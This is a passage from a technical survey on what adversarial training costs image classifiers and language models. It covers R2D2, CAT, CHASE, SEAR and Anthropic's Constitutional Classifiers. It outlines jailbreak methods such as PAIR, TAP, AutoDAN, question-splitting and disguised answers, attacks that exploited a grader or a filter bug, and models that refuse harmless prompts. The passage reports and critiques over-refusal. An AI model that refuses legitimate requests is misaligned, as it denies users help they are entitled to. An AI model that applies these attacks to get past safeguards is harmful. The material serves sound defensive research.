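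However, more data can widen the performance gap between a robust model and a standard one, according to a proof by Chen and co-workers cited in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020). Tsipras and colleagues also found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when they had few images, especially of handwritten digits, and lowered it when they had many. If scarce data were the only cause of the loss, we would expect the opposite. But CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the trend might change again with a much larger set.

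### Separated classes

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a line divided into stripes of width $\varepsilon$, with labels that alternate from one stripe to the next. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no errors on clean inputs, but an adversary that can move each input by $\varepsilon$ can make it misclassify every one. A classifier that predicts the same label everywhere is right half the time, with or without the adversary. Accuracy and robustness conflict in this example because every input is within $\varepsilon$ of inputs with the other label.

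The tradeoff between robustness and accuracy disappears if any two inputs from different classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. A classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class is then right on every clean input. It is also right on inputs altered by at most $\varepsilon$, because each is still within $\varepsilon$ of its own class and more than $\varepsilon$ from every other. In 2020, Yao-Yuan Yang and co-workers argued that the classes in common image datasets are separated in this way, so the loss of accuracy is not inevitable and comes from training methods.

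This is a good argument against treating the constructed tasks as models of photographs. But it shows only that a suitable classifier exists, and there may be too few images available to find it. New photographs of different classes might also be closer together than those in the dataset.

### Adversarial examples that raised clean accuracy

Adversarial examples can improve clean accuracy if the network processes them differently from clean images. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) first confirmed the usual loss on ImageNet. The medium-sized EfficientNet-B3 reached 81.7% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 78.2% when trained only on adversarial images. Training on adversarial images first and clean ones afterwards raised accuracy to 81.5%. For the larger EfficientNet-B7, the same sequence gave 84.8%, slightly above the 84.5% from ordinary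 training.

Xie and colleagues blame the usual loss of accuracy on a mismatch between clean and adversarial images. The mismatch affects batch normalisation, in which the network rescales its internal signals using their average and spread over a batch of training images. Suppose a signal averages 2 on clean images and 6 on adversarial ones. In a batch with equal numbers of each, the average is 4, so the rescaled signal tends to be low on clean images and high on adversarial ones. The network also stores averages from training for later use, and these will be wrong for clean images.

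Their method, AdvProp, gives the network a second set of normalisation layers for adversarial images and trains all the other weights on both clean and adversarial images. This lets the network learn from the adversarial images without distorting the averages for clean ones. The researchers discard the second set after training. AdvProp raised EfficientNet-B7's clean accuracy to 85.2%. The gain was at least 0.6 points for networks larger than EfficientNet-B4 and at most 0.4 points for smaller ones, as would be expected if the adversarial images mainly prevent overfitting, since larger networks overfit more easily.

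*Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that AdvProp takes much more computation than ordinary training, and that shortening it to 15 passes through the data severely reduced its performance. Xie and colleagues' results with AdvProp show that training on adversarial examples need not reduce clean accuracy. These results don't refute the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, which limits the clean and robust accuracy of one classifier. Xie and colleagues tested their classifier on clean, distorted and naturally difficult images, and an improvement on those doesn't show that it would resist an adversary.

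The three explanations fit different parts of the evidence:

| Explanation | Evidence in favour | Evidence that it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| High accuracy requires fragile features | Clean accuracy falls as the adversary gets stronger; weak pixels add accuracy and reduce robustness | People are accurate and hard to fool; image classes appear to be well separated |
| Too little data | Models learn the attacked training images but fail on new ones; unlabelled images help | With more training images, adversarial training began to reduce clean accuracy |
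| Training methods | TRADES improved on an older method in both respects; separate normalisation turned a loss into a gain | Robust models still trail the best ordinary ones after years of new methods |

The explanations disagree most clearly about what would remove the loss of accuracy. If classifying photographs accurately requires fragile features, neither more data nor a better method can remove the loss. A robust model that was as accurate as the best ordinary models would refute this view. No one has built one yet, but that doesn't prove the view is correct.

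### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Robust models have become much better on both measures since 2017. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests them with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 of its models with ordinary ones. The most robust on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet come from Amini and co-workers in 2024, and the leaderboard has no newer models. (*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks first on CIFAR-10 a model by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, but its robust accuracy is lower.)

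The adversary can change each pixel by about 8 levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet. The last two columns apply the split from TRADES:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Natural error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.3% | 47.0% | 12.7% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10: TRADES with $\beta=6$, 2019 | 84.9% | 56.6% | 15.1% | 28.3% |
| CIFAR-10: Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 6.3% | 20.0% |
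| CIFAR-10: Amini and co-workers, 2024 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 6.4% | 18.3% |
| ImageNet: Amini and co-workers, 2024 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 21.2% | 16.7% |

The first two robust accuracies were measured with a weaker attack than AutoAttack, so the real improvement is probably a little larger. TRADES reduced boundary error but increased natural error, whereas the 2024 models have less of both. On ImageNet, more than half of the best model's errors under attack are on images it gets wrong even without an attack.

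These models are still less accurate than ordinary ones. The most robust model's clean accuracy is 5.9 points below the best ordinary model's 99.5% on CIFAR-10, and 12.2 points below the best ordinary model's 91.0% on ImageNet. But the best ordinary models often use different networks, so these gaps don't measure the effect of adversarial training alone. When Bunzel could compare exactly the same type of network with and without robust training, the robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 (41 models) and 8.5 points on ImageNet (30 models). Those averages include many older robust models.

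The comparison could also understate the loss, since about a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models used extra training data, although 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models used none. One robust ImageNet model was 0.39 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart, but Bunzel took some of the ordinary models' accuracies from an older training recipe when a better one was available.

The loss in accuracy is larger on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. Bunzel reports an average loss of 17.5 points, but this includes comparisons between networks that match only approximately. The ordinary accuracy used in the comparison for the most robust model is probably a mistake, because it is 95.34%, exactly the figure Bunzel gives for a similar network on CIFAR-10. The average loss across the ten exact matches is 14.0 points.

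### How far scale can go

Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether larger networks and more data could close the remaining gap. They generated up to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images at a time, trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on them, and fitted the results with

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images and $L$ a loss that combines clean and attacked performance. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while $E$ remains however large they become. The researchers also let $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the artificial images, because better images lowered the loss.

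The fitted formula helped them train more efficiently. They beat the previous record by about one point with a network less than a third of the size and the same computation, and by about three points with more computation. But the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Getting close to that limit would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time, whereas their record model took somewhat more than $10^{21}$ operations. The exact limit could easily be wrong because the prediction goes so far beyond the data, but it suggests that scale alone is an impractical solution.

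The limit may be partly due to invalid images in the test. Three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked images that their best model got wrong. Assuming people would get all the other test images right, their average accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted limit. The researchers classed 727 of the images as invalid because the alteration had made the original object unrecognisable or produced what looked like an object of another class. Excluding these raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%. The estimate for people was bound to rise because their own mistakes largely determined which images were excluded. It also comes from a very small sample, all of them members of the research team.

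Even so, the invalid images cast doubt on the assumption that a slightly altered image keeps its label. Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that attacks also produce such images during training. Training a model to label a clear picture of a bird as a horse could reduce its clean accuracy, as any other wrong label could. The images also weaken the argument from separated classes. The original photographs of birds and horses may be far apart, but if an allowed alteration can make people see a horse as a bird, then some photographs are close enough to the boundary between the classes for the adversary to cross it.

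## What adversarial training costs language models

Adversarial training somewhat lowers an image classifier's accuracy on clean images, which a single number can measure. A language model may get worse at answering exam questions or holding a conversation, and it may start to refuse harmless requests. Each of these needs its own test, because a model can do well on one and badly on another. Redwood's filter did no worse on ordinary stories after adversarial training, but it only had to score text, whereas a chat model must also decide whether to answer each request. The training also takes extra computation.

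| Cost | Usual measure | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Lower capability | MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects |
| Lower capability | MT-Bench | Open-ended questions, with a second model marking the answers |
| Over-refusal | XSTest | 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast |
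| Over-refusal | OR-Bench | Harmless prompts that look like unsafe instructions |
| Extra compute | Passes or GPU-hours | Runs through the network, or time on graphics processors |

### R2D2

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced R2D2, a search-based method. One full run of its gradient-guided search took 20 minutes on a graphics processor, too slow to repeat for every example, so the researchers kept a pool of 180 attacks. At each of 500 training steps, they picked eight, improved them slightly against the current model and trained on the results. Every 50 steps, they restarted a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. They also trained the model on ordinary conversations to keep it useful. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) calls the loss for this part of training a utility loss.

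The gradient-guided search succeeded 5.9% of the time against the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models at the time. Zephyr 7B is a closer comparison because it shares R2D2's starting model and much of its training. R2D2 was more robust than Zephyr to every attack tested, but the gain was smaller for attacks unlike the one used in training, such as having a second model reword the request.

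The loss in conversational ability is harder to establish. R2D2 scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, which Mazeika and colleagues compared with 6.5 for Mistral 7B Instruct. Zephyr's developers reported a score of 7.34, but Zephyr had an extra stage of training on preference data. The loss from adversarial training is therefore probably smaller than the 1.3-point gap with Zephyr, but may be larger than the 0.5-point gap with Mistral.

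R2D2's over-refusal was easy to miss because researchers format prompts differently in different tests. A chat model normally receives each message inside a template, which uses markers to separate the user's words from the reply. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that researchers usually apply the template in safety tests but leave it out of MMLU. The R2D2 model refused many requests with the template, which real users always get, and few without it, so it looked safe in the safety tests and useful on MMLU.

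Some multiple-choice tests can't detect refusals. Scoring on ARC, a set of science questions, only compares the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, so a model that would refuse to answer a question in conversation can still get full marks for it.

### Embedding-space and latent training

The methods that followed R2D2 perturb a model's internal numbers instead of searching for words. Sheshadri and colleagues tested their latent method on Llama 3 8B. Refusal training alone cut the average success rate of their six attacks from 19.6% to 6.0%, and adding perturbations cut it to 1.8%. The model's MMLU score was 63.8% before training, 63.9% after refusal training alone, and 61.3% with perturbations added. The perturbed model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests that GPT-4 had written in the style of the harmful ones.

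Coalson and Hong found much more over-refusal when they compared several methods on the same five models, which had 2 to 14 billion parameters. Their baselines included CAT (the embedding method of Xhonneux and colleagues), latent training, augmented refusal training and DeepRefusal. Augmented refusal training teaches a model to refuse even after the opening of a harmful answer. DeepRefusal, from 2025, removes the model's main refusal direction at random layers and trains it to refuse anyway. The table gives averages over the five models and six jailbreak methods. Alpaca is a collection of everyday instructions, and accuracy is the average on six question-answering and reasoning tests.

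| Training | Attack success | XSTest compliance | Alpaca compliance | Accuracy | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 28.4% | 92.4% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 6.6 |
| Augmented refusal training | 11.1% | 58.8% | 96.8% | 55.4% | 4.9 |
| CAT | 4.5% | 46.4% | 94.7% | 62.7% | 5.6 |
| Latent training | 2.1% | 61.2% | 94.0% | 62.1% | 5.9 |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 59.6% | 94.2% | 62.8% | 5.8 |
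| Coalson and Hong's method | 1.6% | 79.6% | 97.5% | 62.9% | 6.3 |

CAT, latent training and DeepRefusal barely changed accuracy, but they reduced compliance on XSTest by 31 to 46 percentage points. CAT had the most extreme effect on Llama 3 8B, whose compliance fell from 98% to 18% even though its accuracy rose from 61.2% to 62.1%.

The choice of harmless prompts matters just as much. Llama 3 8B with latent training complied with nearly all the harmless requests in Sheshadri and colleagues' test, but with only 60% of the XSTest prompts. Averaging can also hide over-refusal. Coalson and Hong average compliance on XSTest and Alpaca, so CAT scores 70.5% even though it refused more than half of the XSTest prompts.

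They trained their own method on 200 XSTest prompts and tested every method on the other 50. This gave their method an advantage over the baselines, so its 79.6% may not carry over to other kinds of harmless prompts. They also detected refusals by keyword, which can miscount unusual replies. Even so, the drop for the other methods is too large for sampling error to explain.

Training can also lower a model's performance without making it much more robust. Augmented refusal training reduced the average attack success rate on Gemma 2 9B only from 47.5% to 39.6%, but the model's accuracy fell from 67.5% to 51.4%.

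### Adversarial and ordinary questions

A model can also do worse on ordinary questions from new sources, even if it doesn't refuse any. In 2021, Divyansh Kaushik and co-workers tested this in a study of question answering. They randomly assigned workers to write questions either to fool a model or with no model involved, then trained models on each set. Because the assignment was random, differences between the two groups of workers are unlikely to explain the results.

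Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial question sets but worse on a varied set of questions from other domains. Similarly, the classifier of offensive messages improved against attackers but got worse on Wikipedia comments. Adversarial data did better in the 20-round experiment by Wallace and colleagues, but the test sentences were about the same ten paragraphs as the training data. A developer who tests only on attacks could therefore choose the worse model for ordinary use.

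### Compute and model size

R2D2 took 16 hours on eight GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours. Without its pool of attacks, it would have needed a full search for each of eight attacks at each of 500 steps. Those 4,000 searches, at 20 minutes each, would have taken about 1,300 GPU-hours.

Embedding attacks need much less computation. Xhonneux and colleagues count about 166 million passes through the network for R2D2 and 553,000, or 300 times fewer, for CAPO, a version of their method that needs no ordinary conversations. Counting passes exaggerates the saving, because a processor can run many of R2D2's candidate attacks at once. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their method used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours. The GPU-hours figure is closer to how much money a developer would save.

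Developers can save more computation by using a weaker attack. Xhonneux and colleagues replaced CAPO's ten-step attack with a single-step one and got a similar gain in robustness, but at a given level of robustness, the models did slightly worse on ordinary tasks.

A larger model is not a reliable substitute for adversarial training. Mazeika and colleagues compared models of 7 to 70 billion parameters from six families and found no correlation between size and robustness within a family. In work that first appeared in 2024, Nikolaus Howe and colleagues studied the question more directly, using language models as classifiers. Without adversarial training, larger models tended to be modestly more robust, but not on every task. Adversarial training improved robustness far more than spending the same compute on a larger model. Larger models gained more from adversarial training, since they learned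 to resist modified versions of the training attacks faster and better than smaller ones.

But attackers can use more compute too. In some of Howe and co-workers' experiments, attackers and defenders gained about equally from extra compute, and in others attackers gained more. The researchers concluded that adversarial training alone would not solve the problem, even for large models.

### CHASE

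Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, trained a defender on attacks that another model had invented, and reported the resulting over-refusal in unusual detail. Their attacker, a 14-billion-parameter version of Hermes 4, rewrites harmful requests to get answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Its instructions contain no example jailbreaks, so it has to discover what works. For each of 1,000 requests it writes eight versions, and reinforcement learning makes the more successful ones more likely. The reward is

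$$R=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c}{2}\times I.$$

Here $r$ is 1 if the defender refuses and 0 otherwise. The other three variables are ratings from 0 to 1: $s$ for how specific the answer is, $c$ for how convincing it is, and $I$ for how well it fulfils the original request. Multiplying by $I$ stops the attacker from succeeding by asking for something innocent. A rewrite that scores 0.9 on the first part and 0.1 on $I$ gets a reward of 0.09, while one that scores 0.5 on both gets 0.25. If the parts were added, the two rewrites would get the same reward.

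The defender, also Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trains in two stages. The first stage uses about 800 plain harmful requests and about 800 rewrites that have fooled the defender. Its reward is 0 for complying and between 0.55 and 1 for refusing, depending on the quality of the refusal. This kind of reinforcement learning compares several replies to the same prompt, so the defender learns little when all the replies refuse or all comply. At first it nearly always refused the plain requests and complied with the rewrites, but the training still raised its refusal rate on the rewrites from 0% to 48%.

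In the second stage, the researchers sampled many replies to each rewrite and kept the best refusal. If no reply was a refusal, another model wrote one. They then trained the defender to imitate these refusals, its own refusals of the plain requests, and helpful answers to everyday Alpaca instructions. They describe the mixture both as three equal parts and as an even split between harmful and harmless. If the three parts were equal, two thirds of the examples would have been refusals, which could have contributed to the over-refusal.

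They tested the defender on five attacks it hadn't trained on. For comparison, they trained a second defender the same way on successful attacks from PAIR, in which a model keeps rewording a request based on the target's replies. The scores below are averages over two sets of 100 harmful requests, and run from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a fully specific and convincing harmful answer.

| Attack | Before training | After CHASE | After training on PAIR |
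|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR: repeated rewording | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| TAP: branching search over rewordings | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| AutoDAN: evolving prompts by mutation | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| PAP: persuasion techniques | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Translation into less common languages | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Average** | **0.48** | **0.27** | **0.34** |

The averages include PAIR, the attack the second defender trained on, so they make its gain look broader than it was. On the other four attacks, CHASE reduced the average score by 51%, while training on PAIR reduced it by 9%. Training on a wider range of attacks therefore seems to have helped with new ones. The gain may be slightly inflated, because one appendix lists JailbreakBench, the source of half the test requests, among the attacker's training data, but another appendix mentions only the other source, BeaverTails.

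The defender also blocked every stored PAIR and gradient-guided attack in a standard set of prompts from JailbreakBench, but handwritten role-play jailbreaks from the same collection succeeded 27.8% of the time. When PAIR could adapt to the defender, it still scored 0.51.

The defender's MT-Bench score fell from 7.42 to 5.50, mostly because of worse answers in mathematics, science and the humanities. It refused none of 100 harmless Alpaca instructions, but it had trained on others from the same collection. On XSTest, it refused 55.6% of the harmless prompts:

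| Type of harmless prompt (25 of each) | Refused |
|---|---|
| Privacy of public figures | 4% |
| Definitions | 24% |
| Historical events | 32% |
| Words with a second, harmless meaning | 56% |
| Nonsensical discrimination against a real group | 56% |
| Real discrimination against an invented group | 60% |
| Violent-sounding verbs with harmless targets | 72% |
| Figurative language | 76% |
| Privacy of fictional characters | 84% |
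| Harmless contexts, such as games and fiction | 92% |

Markasserithodi and colleagues don't report an XSTest result for the model before training. Most of these refusals are probably new, though, because the closely related Llama 3 8B complied with 98% of harmless XSTest prompts in Coalson and Hong's tests.

The researchers argue that refusing fictional requests is both the defence's drawback and its strength. Most jailbreaks use pretence or role-play, so a model that refuses such requests will block many of them. They acknowledge that the defender judges requests by their framing instead of the user's intent. This could be acceptable for a service that doesn't need fiction, but it would make the model nearly useless to a novelist or a game designer.

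But the pattern of refusals only partly supports this argument. The defender refused about three quarters of the prompts with figurative language or harmless targets, which need not involve fiction or role-play. It also refused more than half of the prompts that merely contained a word with a second meaning. Some of its over-refusal therefore looks like an ordinary reaction to alarming words. Role-play jailbreaks also still worked in some cases, so refusing harmless fiction doesn't reliably block harmful fiction.

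Two more cycles of attack and training reduced the average harm score to 0.16 and then 0.12. The attacker got past the defender more often in its own tests, but the answers it obtained became less convincing and specific. The paper reports the effects on MT-Bench and XSTest only for the first cycle, so the later cycles may have increased over-refusal.

### Competing rewards

Kim and Kumar tried to reduce over-refusal by changing how a model reasons before it answers. They argue that if a model avoids every harmful thought, it can't work out whether an ambiguous request is harmful, so it refuses. When they tested four open reasoning models on 1,000 harmful prompts, the reasoning rarely became harmful, but when it did, the answer tended to become harmful too.

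SEAR, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, receives separate rewards on harmful prompts for harmful reasoning and for a safe answer. On harmless prompts, it receives a reward for being helpful. This is a form of adversarial training in which the attack comes from the model's own reasoning.

The researchers measured safety as the share of two kinds of jailbreak that the model resisted, and compliance as its rate of answering harmless prompts from XSTest and two similar collections. They combined safety $D$ and compliance $C$ into a single score:

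$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2+C^2}{2}}.$$

SEAR scored 0.930. The same starting model scored 0.892 when it trained only on the safety of its answers, and 0.910 when both rewards applied to the whole text. TARS-7B, an earlier model several times larger, scored 0.909.

This formula measures a trade-off poorly because it favours uneven results. A model that refuses everything has $D=1$ and $C=0$ and scores 0.71, slightly more than a model that achieves 0.7 on both. SEAR's score is high enough that both $D$ and $C$ must be at least 0.85, since neither can exceed 1.

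SEAR also gave safer answers when the researchers replaced the start of its reasoning with harmful text. On one set of prompts, its answers had an average safety score of 0.90, compared with 0.87 after training on answers alone and 0.61 for Qwen3 1.7B, an ordinary model of similar size.

SEAR's low over-refusal could partly come from its training data, because a tenth of the harmless prompts came from OR-Bench. But the two alternative versions trained on the same data, so the data can't explain SEAR's advantage over them. CHASE and SEAR used different models and tests, so a direct comparison is unreliable. Still, SEAR's results suggest that a model can resist some attacks without refusing most harmless prompts that resemble them.

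### Why a null correlation does not make robustness free

If robustness required over-refusal, we might expect models that refuse more harmless prompts to answer fewer harmful ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, looked for this pattern in 21 open models and found almost no correlation ($r=-0.032$, $p=0.89$). Some of their results on OR-Bench show why:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
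|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Qwen did well on both measures and Airavata did badly on both, so a high refusal rate is not evidence that a model is safe. But the result doesn't show what would happen if a developer made one of these models more robust. Models differ in how cautious they are and in how well they can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A more cautious model refuses more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, while a model with better judgement makes fewer errors of both kinds. Across a group of models, these two effects can cancel out.

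Suppose there are two models, each with a lenient and a strict version:

| Invented model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Poor judgement, lenient | 8% | 24% |
| Poor judgement, strict | 24% | 8% |
| Good judgement, lenient | 2% | 6% |
| Good judgement, strict | 6% | 2% |

The correlation across the four versions is 0.03, about as close to zero as in the real data. Yet making either model stricter triples its rate of over-refusal. To avoid this increase, a developer has to improve the model's judgement, and the correlation doesn't measure how hard that is.

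The correlation is also imprecise. With 21 models, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so the data are compatible with a moderate relationship in either direction. The models aren't independent, since several come from the same families. Al Hasan and Biswas found that the labels from their two judge models often differed on which answers were harmful, though they matched well on over-refusal.

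Their harmful prompts came from fixed collections, whereas an adversary adapts its prompts to the model. In Coalson and Hong's experiments, the original Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 1% of plain harmful requests, but the gradient-guided search succeeded 58% of the time. A low rate of harmful answers in the audit is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

Experiments that vary the training of a single model are more informative. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of Gemma with different attack strengths and penalties for departing from the original model. The models ranged from a robust one with no useful ability to one that was slightly more capable than the original but less robust. Training against stronger attacks generally made the models more robust and lowered their MMLU scores.

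With a better method, adversarial training can do little harm to a model's ordinary behaviour. Coalson and Hong varied how much weight their training of Gemma 2 2B gave to preserving that behaviour. With no weight on it, the model complied with 40.8% of harmless prompts and the average attack succeeded 0.1% of the time. With the highest weight they tried, compliance rose to 94.5% and attack success to 1.8%. The original model's attack success rate was 54.8%, so training with the highest weight still lowered it by 53 percentage points. Lowering it by a further 1.7 points more than halved the model's compliance with harmless prompts.

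## Filters in deployed AI systems

Developers can avoid some of the drawbacks of retraining a chat model by training a separate filter instead. Anthropic did this to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In preliminary experiments, its researchers had fine-tuned a model on successful attacks, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to computer code. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the two filters they built instead. An input classifier checks the user's message, and an output classifier checks Claude's answer as Claude writes it.

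### Training data from written rules

Redwood had people label every training example. Anthropic generates most of its examples from a set of written rules:

1. The researchers write a constitution that lists categories of forbidden and permitted content. In the version for chemical weapons, the forbidden categories include acquiring and producing restricted chemicals. The permitted ones include school chemistry and cooking, as well as harmful subjects that have nothing to do with chemistry, such as counterfeiting.
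2. A language model without safety training writes questions in every category and answers them. A second model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Programs and language models make varied copies of these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. For automated red teaming, a language model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and invents new ones, including long conversations. The researchers keep attacks that succeed.
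5. The researchers add a pool of harmless text from contractors.
6. They train the classifiers on the mixture and set the thresholds.

This procedure avoids most of the labelling, because a question written for a forbidden category is harmful as long as the model followed its instructions. Adding examples from the permitted categories also improved robustness by over 40%, probably because the classifier could better separate harmful text from harmless text and so catch more attacks without blocking more harmless requests.

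When Sharma and colleagues trained on every attack from automated red teaming that seemed to succeed, the classifiers blocked too many harmless requests. Many of the attacks had also drifted from the original question, as Redwood's paraphrases often did. The researchers therefore kept an attack only if the answer it produced overlapped enough with an unguarded model's answer to the original question. They balanced these attacks with a similar number of harmless questions about dangerous topics, and the two together usually made up less than 2% of the training data.

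These examples improved an early prototype, but the researchers left them out of a later version because the harmless questions were too close to the forbidden categories and added noise. The later version was therefore not adversarially trained in the narrow sense. The researchers still learned from failures, but mostly by revising the rules and generating new data. For example, if a classifier kept blocking a harmless subject, they could add that subject to the permitted categories and retrain.

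### Scoring an answer as the model writes it

Users expect to see an answer appear word by word, so the output classifier has to check the answer while it is being generated. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

Let an answer have $n$ tokens, let $h$ be 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and let $p_k$ be the classifier's estimate after $k$ tokens. The loss is

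$$L=\lambda L_{\text{text}}+\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big[-h\ln p_k-(1-h)\ln(1-p_k)\big].$$

The sum penalises the classifier at every token for disagreeing with the label of the whole answer. On a harmful answer, an estimate of 20% adds 1.6 to the loss and an estimate of 90% adds 0.1. The term $L_{\text{text}}$ is the usual next-token prediction loss. It is a regulariser that discourages overfitting, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

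Once the filter has stopped an answer, a lower score on a later token can't restart it. The highest score so far therefore determines what the user sees, and Sharma and colleagues bring this into the training gradually. If $z_k$ is the classifier's raw score at token $k$ and $\sigma$ converts a raw score to a probability, the estimate is

$$p_k=(1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_k)+\omega\max_{j\le k}\sigma(z_j).$$

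The weight $\omega$ starts at 0, so that the classifier learns from every token separately, and rises to 1 by three quarters of the way through training. Using the maximum score from the start would make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token would affect the classifier's weights.

### The prototype and the paid attackers

Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne to attack the prototype, and about 183 were active. It gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so they describe the total as over 3,000 hours.

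None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. When the researchers required detail similar to that of the unguarded model's answers, the most successful participant had answers to six questions across all their reports. One report that at first looked like a universal jailbreak relied on a software error that released up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

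The prototype achieved this with very strict thresholds, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The test therefore shows that a filter can withstand a long attack, but with a refusal rate too high for any ordinary product.

Even the partial successes may overstate what the attackers obtained. An automated grader awarded points for technical details that also appeared in answers from an unguarded model. The best attacks mostly exploited the grader, either by wording the question so innocently that the answer was less useful or by asking for very long answers that happened to contain enough of those details.

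Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to explain why they concentrate on universal jailbreaks. Suppose a dangerous project has 50 steps and fails if any step fails. With an unguarded model, an attacker completes each step with probability 95%. With the filter, the attacker gets a full answer 60% of the time and half the detail otherwise, which lowers the chance per step to

$$0.6\times95\%+0.4\times50\%=77\%.$$

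The chance of completing all 50 steps falls from 7.7% to about one in 470,000. The researchers present this only as an illustration. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, but a real attacker could notice a mistake and ask again.

### The later version and the automated test

The later version guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet only against questions about chemical weapons. Its classifiers were built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, and had more training data and a longer list of permitted subjects. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they reduced the jailbreak success rate in an automated test from 86% to 4.4%. The attempts the system refused included some that used techniques left out of the training data.

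The improvement is far too large to be chance, but the test was easier than an attack by a person. The jailbreaks targeted only ten questions and did not adapt to the classifiers' responses, although the researchers had designed some of them to get past such filters. Sharma and colleagues also chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak dataset, subject to limits on false positives, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is. Finally, they graded complete answers, but a separate check found that in 1.17% of attempts the filter stopped the answer only after the user would have seen harmful information.

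The classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, in a random sample of 5,000 conversations on Claude.ai. The increase was not statistically significant. The classifiers also increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

The classifiers affected chemists much more than the average over all traffic indicates. They wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU but 26% of those in GPQA, a harder, postgraduate-level set. In a sample of ordinary users' chemistry conversations, Claude refused 3.6% without the classifiers, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. Larger classifiers made fewer errors of this kind at the same level of robustness, which suggests that some of the errors came from a limited ability to interpret the chemistry.

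### The public demonstration

In February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to attack a version of Claude guarded by classifiers for chemical weapons content. Participants had a week to obtain detailed answers to eight questions. Four succeeded, all after the first five days. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and that another had come close.

Anthropic counts 339 participants, excluding everyone who did not pass the first question, and they spent about 3,700 hours on the attempt. An automated grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would not know. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in ordinary use it could have responded to the attacks it saw.

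The demonstration's result is compatible with the earlier one. If attackers find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, they will still find none in 4,720 hours about 28% of the time. The prototype may have been more robust because it refused so much more, but these two tests can't establish that.

### Judging questions and answers together

Further attacks on the classifiers exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could split a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces, or have Claude disguise its answer so that it seemed harmless to a classifier that checked it without the question. The disguises also lowered Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 74% to 32% in one attack and to 49% in another. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's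 ability even less.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. This required 50% more computation because a larger model now read every answer.

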